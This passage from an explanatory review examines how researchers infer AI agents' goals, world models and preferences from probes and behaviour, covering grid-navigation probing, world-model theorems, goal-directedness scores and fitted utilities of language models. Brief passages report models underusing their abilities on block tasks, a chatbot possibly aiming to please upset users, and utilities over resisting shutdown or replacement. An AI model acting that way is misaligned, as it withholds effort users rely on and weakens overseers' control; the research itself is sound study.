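The researchers trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason, to test what information about the grid they contained. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or empty. A small nonlinear network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, it classified 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

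The decoded maps were blurred. The probe rarely missed the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. The maps showed walls less clearly.

The probe read the map less accurately after the model had finished reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Another probe estimated the number of steps to the goal, with an average error of 3.2 steps before reasoning and 2.7 after. This improvement is uncertain because the same probe did slightly worse after reasoning by a second measure of fit.

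The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. The best decoder identified the first move in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five moves or more, the earlier activations were more informative, but the decoder got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

Getting five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time is not clear evidence of a plan, because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. Random guessing would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts, but if the model kept going straight 65% of the time, a decoder that found only the first move and repeated it would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%, of cases. Arghal and colleagues showed that larger decoders were not consistently better, which is evidence against the decoder working out the route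 for itself. They would also need to compare the decoder with one that repeats its first move.

The 66.5% accuracy is surprisingly low. The model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, so a perfect decoder should be right nearly every time. A network may therefore have information that a probe fails to find.

The researchers next asked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. For each step, they worked out the shortest routes on that map and on the real grid.

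| Grid size | Moves on a shortest route in the real grid | On a shortest route in the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that would be right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate map of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. The internal evidence mainly adds predictions of specific mistakes. If the decoded map puts the goal one square too far to the left, we can expect a particular wrong turn that we couldn't have foreseen from the grid itself.

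However, the map also predicts many wrong turns that the model doesn't take. On 15 × 15 grids, about 13% of all moves were right only on the map, and about 13% were right only on the real grid. On 7 × 7 grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%. So where the map and the grid disagree, the map predicts the model's moves at best about as well as the grid does. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it was bound to, because it makes more moves count as correct.

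Finally, they tested whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one to the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer, at the right places in the text, did. The second result is weak evidence about beliefs, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing it the other grid.

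This study therefore meets the first condition for explicit representation, partly supports the second and doesn't meet the third. The model usually reaches the goal, so it must use some information about where the goal is. It may spread that information over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or the activations they read may be a by-product that doesn't affect its choice.

### Objections to reading goals from internal states

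Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a probe could find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable because so many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

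Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier had to find a code that many separate networks shared, while Bush and colleagues read the activations of one network as it played. A shared code would be hard to find even if every network had a clear goal. For example, a layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes. A probe used to predict a particular network only has to work on that network.

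Because one goal can be implemented in many ways, a search that finds nothing may have missed a goal that is there. Even the small maze network seems to have tracked cheese through more than the 11 channels, so a researcher who disabled those channels could not have assumed that the network no longer tracked cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. That is a good reason not to look only for a stored representation of the outcome. But researchers can also probe for progress, as Arghal and colleagues did when they decoded the distance to the goal.

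Their remaining objection is that a goal depends partly on the world outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of looking for something yellow, and we could not learn from its head alone that the yellow thing is cheese. This may be right as an account of what we mean by "goal", but the internal description can be better for prediction. If we say that the mouse wants cheese, we should expect it to ignore a yellow gem, but if we say that it looks for yellow things, we should expect it to go to the gem, as Langosco and colleagues' third agent usually did.

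## What behaviour implies about internal structure, and the reverse

Bush and colleagues had to look inside their Sokoban network to find out that it formed plans. If only a planner could pass a particular test of behaviour, we could infer planning from the result without looking inside the network.

### A machine that converses from a table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a hypothetical machine that passes the Turing test without any reasoning. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed period, such as an hour. To build Block's machine, programmers would list every conversation that could fit into the hour and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next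 line.

Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. The argument applies to more than conversation. For any finite list of situations, a lookup table can give the same responses as a system that reasons, so no finite record of behaviour logically implies a particular mechanism.

Some philosophers reply that internal differences matter to intelligence only if they change what a system does or would do. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviour in another way, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. For example, the judge could keep typing after the hour ends, when the table has no more lines.

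Nobody could build such a table. If the judge chose each remark from only a thousand possibilities, 27 remarks would allow 10⁸¹ different sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's conclusion about intelligence depends only on the machine being logically possible, but someone predicting a real system can ignore mechanisms that would not fit in the universe.

A table of every sum of two 20-digit numbers would have nearly 10⁴⁰ entries, so a program that fits in a kilobyte can't contain it. If the program gets a hundred randomly chosen sums right, it is almost certainly working them out. A program that failed on more than 5% of such sums would pass this test less than 0.6% of the time. But we couldn't tell from the hundred sums whether the program adds the digits from right to left or uses some less familiar method, or whether it would add 21-digit numbers correctly.

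### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often take this to mean that anything that controls its surroundings well must have an internal model of them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less. It rates a regulator by how predictable the regulator makes the outcome. Suppose a room stays at 20°C if the heater is on in cold weather and off in mild weather. A regulator that switched the heater on or off at random on cold days would make the temperature less predictable, so the best regulator responds to each kind of weather in one fixed way. The theorem's "model" is this fixed correspondence between weather and response.

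Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the regulator's response could be the same in every situation. If the heater has its own thermostat, the best regulator may leave it on all year and still count as a model of the weather. By the theorem's measure of goodness, a regulator that reliably kept the room at 5°C would be as good as one that kept it at 20°C. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also notes criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

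In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result, that an observer can describe a regulator as updating beliefs about its environment. The observer supplies this description, and the model it attributes to the regulator may be trivial, so the theorem also covers systems that regulate without any apparent model. It doesn't help us predict what a regulator will do in conditions it has never encountered.

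### Agents that adapt to change

We can require a system to adapt to new conditions as well as show good control in familiar ones. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If somebody replaced his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he would water it less. They consider this kind of adaptation the most important feature of goal-directed agents.

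Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which adapts well enough must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of which things affect which others and how strongly. They assume that:

- the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that its utility depends on
- the best decision depends on how likely different conditions are
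- we know the agent's utility function
- the agent does well after any change to the variables, provided that the change to each one doesn't depend on the others, and after any random mixture of such changes.

Janine and her umbrella fit these assumptions. With the utilities we gave her earlier (8 for taking the umbrella, and 10 or 0 for leaving it), she should take it when the chance of rain is above 0.2. We want to find out how likely she thinks rain is on an ordinary day, a probability we can call *p*. Suppose we have a machine that makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and we always tell her the value of *q*. The chance of rain is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If Janine begins to take her umbrella when *q* passes 0.1, then

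0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.2,

so *p* is 1/9, or about 11%.

If she makes mistakes, we learn less. If all we know is that her regret, measured in expected utility, never exceeds 0.5, she might switch at any chance of rain between 0.15 and 0.25, and *p* could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The model may also omit weak causal connections.

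The agent must also know what causes what. Barometers tend to fall before rain, so Janine can use one to predict rain without knowing whether it causes the rain. But if her nephew moves the needle to "storm" and tells her he did, she will make the right decision only if she knows that barometers don't affect the weather.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, an optimal agent's policies after every change determine the full causal model of whatever affects its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable whose effects on expected utility exactly cancel out. Conversely, an agent with the causal model could use it to work out the best decision after any of these changes.

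The theorem, however, starts from the policies the agent has *after* each change. If Janine needed a month of getting soaked to adapt to each setting of the rain machine, we could still infer *p* from her eventual policies, but not that she knew *p* beforehand.

### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that stays in one environment and receives many different goals. They assume the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance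 of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate.

They show that we can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticking door, which opens on 30% of pushes. We don't know that figure and want to learn it by giving the robot goals. We ask it to push the door ten times and let it choose between two ways to succeed. It can step on a red square first, and succeed if the door opens at most *r* times, or step on a blue square first, and succeed if the door opens more than *r* times. We repeat this with different values of *r*.

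| *r* | Chance that the door opens at most *r* times | Chance that it opens more than *r* times | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A robot that always takes the better option switches from blue to red at *r* = 3. It would switch there only if the door opened between about 26% and 36% of the time, so the probability must lie in that range. With a hundred pushes, the robot would switch at *r* = 30, and we could narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

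A less capable robot might switch in the wrong place. If its failure rate can be as high as 40%, it could choose red at *r* = 2, because a 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the 62% it could have had. Reading its choices as if it were perfect, we would put the probability between 16% and 26%, which is wrong. Richens and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their general result. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the one we recover, then

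|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with a depth of 51, and at most 0.05 with a depth of 201. An agent that is only sure to succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If pushing the door breaks its glass once in a thousand pushes, the error for a perfect agent with a depth of 51 is guaranteed only to be at most about 0.006, six times the probability itself. The robot could therefore treat the accident as impossible and still meet the criterion. This limits how well we can use the recovered model to check that the robot is safe, since serious accidents are often rare.

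An agent that only has to achieve its goal with its next action doesn't need a world model. A robot trying to open a door on its next attempt has to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but not whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals.

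Few agents will meet a standard that applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

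### What "contains a world model" means

The phrase "world model" is ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video. Richens and colleagues say an agent contains a world model if its policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within some error. They point out that meeting this definition doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

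A table listing the right first step for every goal would also switch from blue to red at *r* = 3. By this definition, the table contains a world model, although it calculates nothing about the door. So meeting a demanding behavioural criterion can guarantee that a system has certain information, but not that the information takes a particular form.

This is much weaker than explicit representation, which we test by finding the information inside the network and changing it. We decoded the 30% from the robot's choices without examining its activations. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the model too, because they determine the policy. But we had to compare the robot's choices for several values of *r* to recover the 30%. While the robot pursues any one goal, its activations may contain little more than the choice between red and blue, so a researcher who probed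 them for the 30% might find nothing.

The recovered figure also describes the door, and not necessarily what the robot expects of it. An observer who had already tested the door would learn nothing new from the figure. Richens and colleagues can recover the robot's own expectations if they assume instead that it does nearly as well as possible *by its own model*. Suppose the robot switched at *r* = 6. We would then infer that it expects the door to open between 55% and 64% of the time, and we could predict that it will waste time at the door when a longer route would be quicker. To make this prediction, we have to assume that the robot has a world model and acts on it. The original theorem didn't need that assumption.

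Richens and colleagues object that researchers who edit a network's activations make a similar assumption. They argue that expecting a network to behave sensibly after an edit amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model, so the result can't show that it has one. The researchers' reasoning would be circular if they took the sensible behaviour for granted, but they test for it, and the test can fail. For example, when Arghal and colleagues copied activations at a single layer of their language model, the model's choice never changed.

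### Two world models that fit the same data

An observer usually sees an agent in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well the observer can predict what the agent will do in a new one. They assume that the agent has a causal world model and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it trained. The observer knows all this and has unlimited data from that environment.

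In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for five equally common types of patient. Two-fifths of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The table shows which treatments work for each type and what the AI would expect under two world models that make identical predictions when nobody takes the second drug.

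| Type of patient | Blood pressure already at that level? | What works without the drug | What works with it, if the drug favours A | What works with it, if the drug favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | A | Neither |
| 3 | No | A | A | B |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | A | B |

Without the drug, B works for three types and A for two, so the AI chooses B. With the drug, one model predicts that A works for 80% of patients and B for 40%, while the other predicts 20% for A and 80% for B. The AI might therefore choose either treatment, and we can't determine which from any amount of data on patients who don't take the drug.

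We can see why by dividing the patients into two groups. The drug doesn't change the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. Among them, B works for one more type than A does, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points over the whole population. The drug gives types 2, 3 and 5 new blood pressures, and a model that fits the data could make any prediction about them. They could therefore raise or lower B's lead by up to 60 points, putting it anywhere from −40 to +80.

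If the drug left four of the five types unchanged, and B worked for two more of those four than A did, the remaining type couldn't reverse the result, so we could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision. They prove exactly when this is possible for changes that fix variables at known values.

If the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently, but we have no idea how, we can't rule out any decision it might make. It can help to know how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population, or that the AI's model is correct in several environments. We also need to know what the AI is trying to achieve. If it pursues a substitute for health, and we don't know how closely the two are related, we again can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

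We can't infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the environment where we observed it. One example is whether an AI believes that a male patient would have done better had he been a woman. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never answer questions of this kind from behaviour, even approximately, so behaviour alone can't establish that the AI believes its decisions are fair.

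These limits don't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires knowing the agent's policies after a very large set of changes. Data on what the AI prescribes to people who take the second drug would show whether it expects A or B to work better for them, but the observer wanted a prediction because she had no such data. A behavioural test can provide the predictions we would get from reading a world model only if it covers enough of the conditions under which we want to predict behaviour.

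The limits also concern only what the observer can be certain of, and a decision that the observer can't rule out may still be very unlikely. A doctor who knew how similar drugs interact with the treatments could use that knowledge to bet reasonably on A or B, even though the AI's behaviour alone wouldn't justify the bet.

### From internal goals to behaviour

If an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what its world model is, we may do better to read its beliefs and goals directly, as researchers try to do with probes. But in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a paper on what an AI system needs in order to be an agent, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues that goals inside a system don't guarantee that its behaviour as a whole makes sense.

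Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness, which concerns only a system's behaviour, from goal-directedness, which requires real internal representations of goals. An instrumentalist holds that every system with goals is at least somewhat coherent, because without a coherent pattern in its behaviour we would have no basis for attributing goals to it. A realist can accept that a system might have two goals that undermine each other.

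Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants to keep the respect of friends, who will think less of anyone who gorges. The guest has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. Someone who skips the starter to impress the friends and then takes four puddings gives up some food and still loses the friends' respect.

Suppose researchers look inside a delivery robot and find two goals, to take a parcel to the third floor and to keep its battery charged. Both goals pass every test for explicit representation. The parcel is ten steps from its destination. At each step, the robot pursues the delivery with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it returns to its charger and has to start again.

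An observer who decoded the delivery goal could predict each step with 90% accuracy. But the robot must choose delivery ten times in a row to reach the third floor on its first attempt, which happens only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A robot that chose between the goals once, with the same odds, and then kept to its choice would deliver the parcel on 90% of its first attempts. The two robots have the same goals and weights, and differ only in the mechanism that keeps them to a choice.

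Shea concludes that an account of agency based on internal representations should include "coherence mechanisms", which keep a system's goals and actions from undermining one another. A simple example would be a rule that the robot must finish a delivery before it considers its battery. The intentions in a belief-desire-intention program seem to do the same job.

Shea expects such mechanisms to matter more as systems become more sophisticated, because a system with more complex ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour has more ways to defeat its own purposes. Some of that sophistication also helps, since a system that compares whole plans may notice when two of them conflict. Even a small network can lack unity, as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent shows with its two different substitutes for the coin.

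It is less clear that coherence belongs in the definition of an agent. People are often incoherent, as Shea accepts, and the guest with four puddings is still an agent. Shea avoids the problem by treating coherence as a matter of degree, so that systems with better coherence mechanisms are more fully agents. We can make predictions without settling the definition, because forecasting from a decoded goal requires information about coherence either way. Forecasting from a decoded plan may require less, if the system has already settled the conflict between its goals before forming the plan.

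We can also test a system's coherence through its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues identify a system's goal by seeing which changes in consequences it adapts to, and measure coherence by how similar that goal is across decisions. We could move the destination of the robot's parcel to the fourth floor and check what the robot chooses at the door, in the lift and at the charger. If it changes its route in the lift but returns to the charger just as often, the delivery goal governs only some of its decisions, and we should use that goal to predict only those.

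## Measuring goals and preferences in language models

A language model that does a job badly may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Similarly, a delivery robot that keeps returning to its charger may have a second goal, or its battery may be too weak for the journey. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) first measure what a model can do, then observe how much of that ability it uses.

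### Unwilling or unable

They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score for a task is

GD = (𝔼[*R*] − 𝔼[*R*₀]) / (𝔼[*R*₁] − 𝔼[*R*₀]).

Here *R* is the reward the model earns, *R*₀ is what it would earn by choosing at random, *R*₁ is the most it could earn by fully using its abilities, and 𝔼 stands for the average. A model that uses all its relevant abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A chess beginner who tries hard could score 1 while winning few games. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the model can do.

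The four tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model types commands to measure, lift or stack them. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can take any number of measurements.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities that the researchers measure separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
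| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing possible arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement in the same way, then build it | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined Task | Choose and build an arrangement without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

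In Plan and Execute, a random action has a 20% chance of replacing the one the model chose, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage has a 20% chance of appearing in the reply.

To measure the first ability, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes errors of the same size but otherwise builds the best tower it can. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations is 𝔼[*R*₁] for Information Gathering.

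### Two models that build the same towers

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm high. The tallest two-block tower is 18 cm and the other two are 17 cm and 15 cm, so a random choice averages 16.67 cm.

When its only job is to estimate heights, our first model measures each block four times and averages the results. With errors that small, it should find the best pair about 97% of the time and build towers of 17.97 cm on average. But when its job is to build a tower, it measures each block only once. It then mistakes the 7 cm block for the 8 cm one about 17% of the time, and its towers average 17.82 cm. Its score is

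(17.82 − 16.67) / (17.97 − 16.67) ≈ 0.88.

A second model measures each block once in both tasks. Its towers are as high as the first model's, but it scores 1 because its results on the estimation task suggest it could not have built higher ones. Based on these scores, only the first model should build higher towers if each has to finish estimating the heights before we tell it about the tower.

The first model skipped three-quarters of the measurements but lost only 0.12 points, because its towers were nearly as high without them. The second model may also be able to take more measurements than it does in either task, in which case the method would count its lack of effort as inability. Everitt and colleagues plausibly assume that a short task requires less goal-directedness than a long one, but a model that underuses its ability equally in both will appear fully goal-directed.

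### How far the scores carry over

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but still seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a worse arrangement than it could have.

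Models often do worse in long conversations, which could have explained these results. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models make the estimates one at a time in a single conversation before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the whole task themselves, so conversation length does not fully explain the results.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could do.

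The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order when the researchers let a tower collapse and recorded how high each model built afterwards. This suggests that a model's score on one task helps predict its behaviour on others. However, the tasks overlap heavily. All four use the same blocks, two involve measuring them, and three involve choosing between arrangements, so a model that neglects one of these steps would score badly on several tasks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing that goal-directedness has predictive power would ideally require hundreds of tasks in tens of fields.

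Even among tasks with blocks, the type of task matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all their ability in Plan and Execute, though no model did that task perfectly. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when it had nothing else to do, but no better than the other models at the whole task, so a prediction based only on its building ability would have been too high.

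The researchers could not evaluate models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. So the results may not apply to the reasoning models that have since become standard.

The formula also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If developers trained the model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, it might take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead. We could test this by adding a command that returns ten measurements at once. A model that was saving time should use the command, while one that didn't care about accuracy would have no reason to.

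Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a more detailed profile, with separate scores for abilities such as remembering earlier facts and changing strategy after an error. They expect agents with the same overall success rate but different profiles to fail in different ways once people use them. This prediction would be useful, but they leave testing it to future work.

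### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

The block tasks give a model a goal and measure how hard the model pursues it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead tried to find out what models prefer when nobody has given them a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B".

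Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility that varies. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose every variance is 0.5 and a model chooses a parrot over a goldfish 84% of the time, which puts the parrot 1 unit above the goldfish. If it also chooses the goldfish over a houseplant 84% of the time, the parrot must be 2 units above the houseplant, and we can predict that the model will choose the parrot over the houseplant 98% of the time.

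Unlike a utility function we construct from a complete policy, this one can fail to fit the choices, because the 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs and the formula has only 1,000 numbers to adjust. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used in the fitting, and found that accuracy rose steadily with model scale. Larger models also answered more decisively, and were less likely to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed such a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

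Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete. But a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no way to show that it prefers neither, so this test can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley thinks advanced agents may have.

### Do the utilities predict other choices?

They next asked whether the same utilities explain other kinds of choices. They compared the utility a model gave a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of the gamble's possible results. The two were closer in larger models. This was also true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, such as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

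Another test examined whether models value some outcomes as means to others. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting situations, which led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations were more consistent with valuing them for the endings they made likely. Substituting unrealistic probabilities gave a poor fit, which suggests that the models' answers depended on which endings usually follow from which situations.

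The test furthest from the original format let models answer in their own words. One question asked which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, far better than guessing among many paintings. But the utilities failed to predict the choice in up to 40% of cases, even though the choice was still hypothetical and only the answer format had changed.

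Linear probes trained on the larger models' activations could predict the utilities, though this doesn't show that the models use that information when making choices.

The result that drew most attention was about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, and looked for numbers that gave two countries the same utility. By this method GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such rates very sensitive. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that their values of *b* differ by 2.3. An error of only 0.7 in that difference would double the rate or halve it.

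### Wording, order and answer format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a different answer format. GPT-4o ranked lives by nationality when it had to choose from four answers that each favoured one side, but consistently valued them equally when a neutral fifth answer was available.

Other models are often neutral too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of these two answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

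One could reply that a forced choice reveals a slight preference that the model's polite answers would otherwise conceal. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked directly. Both results could accurately describe the same model. The forced choice is the better guide to what the model will do when it has one place left to fill and two people to choose from. It would be a poor guide to what the model does when it can ask for more information or share the benefit.

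The order of the options also affects the answer, so Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. A model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent, as it should. But suppose a model picks the parrot 90% of the time when the parrot comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, and the fitted utility describes that average. Anyone who uses the model will ask in only one order, and 60% is the wrong forecast for either.

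*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also uses both orders, and notes that people's moral judgements shift with order and wording too. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. The comparison with people is a fair answer to the claim that a single inconsistency rules out having preferences, but it doesn't make the model's next choice easier to predict.

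Changing the instructions can also have large effects. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models moral dilemmas with compromises among the options. All 12 chose the compromises less often when the researchers removed the criteria for a good answer from the prompt. With a prompt that emphasised resolving conflicts, 11 chose them more often than with the original wording.

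*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the setting in which a model works changes how it ranks countries. It then fits separate utilities for each setting, using 50 outcomes, including stopping a shutdown and being replaced. If the rankings differ between settings, we should fit utilities in the setting where we want to predict the model's choices.

### Later models

Newer models also give coherent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) again fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

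*Incoherent Values?* (2026) looks for incoherence by gradually varying a statement and having the model compare each version with the same alternative. For example, a model that prefers saving 100 people to some other benefit should also prefer saving 1,000 people to that benefit.

A model could choose inconsistently in comparisons like these even if fitted utilities predict most of its other choices. Most pairs in a mixed list of outcomes are probably far apart in utility, so a rough ranking is enough to predict the choice. A rough ranking helps much less when a statement varies by degrees, because some versions may have almost the same utility as the alternative. We might therefore trust a fitted utility to predict that a model prefers curing a disease to finding a coin, but not how many coins it would take to reverse that preference.

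*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models to judge options on behalf of a user who has described what she likes, and tests whether the answers fit a single set of dollar values. Answers could pass this test and still misrepresent her preferences.

### What a chatbot wants

In 2025 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman used interpretationism, Dennett's approach to beliefs and desires, to ask what ChatGPT wants. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, having beliefs and desires doesn't require intelligence, consciousness or any particular internal states. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

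An interpretationist has to choose between rival accounts of a chatbot's desires by how well each explains the chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that a related view, on which beliefs and desires are dispositions, would require us to consider everything the system is disposed to do. Its answers to a questionnaire are only a small part of that.

Suppose a chatbot reviews 20 business plans with serious mistakes and points out the mistakes in 14. One account is that it wants to help and does what helps 90% of the time. Another is that it wants to please and does what pleases 90% of the time. The first account makes the record about 43 million times more probable than the second does (9⁸, because the chatbot pointed out the mistakes in eight more plans than it let pass). If we compared only these two accounts, we would be almost certain that the chatbot wants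 to help, even though a coin toss makes the record about four times more probable than that account does.

We might then notice that all six failures involved users who seemed upset. If the chatbot wants to help most people but comfort those who are upset, and acts on those goals 90% of the time, the record is over 100,000 times more probable than if a coin toss decided its behavior. Since we came up with this explanation after seeing the record, we should test it on new users before trusting it.

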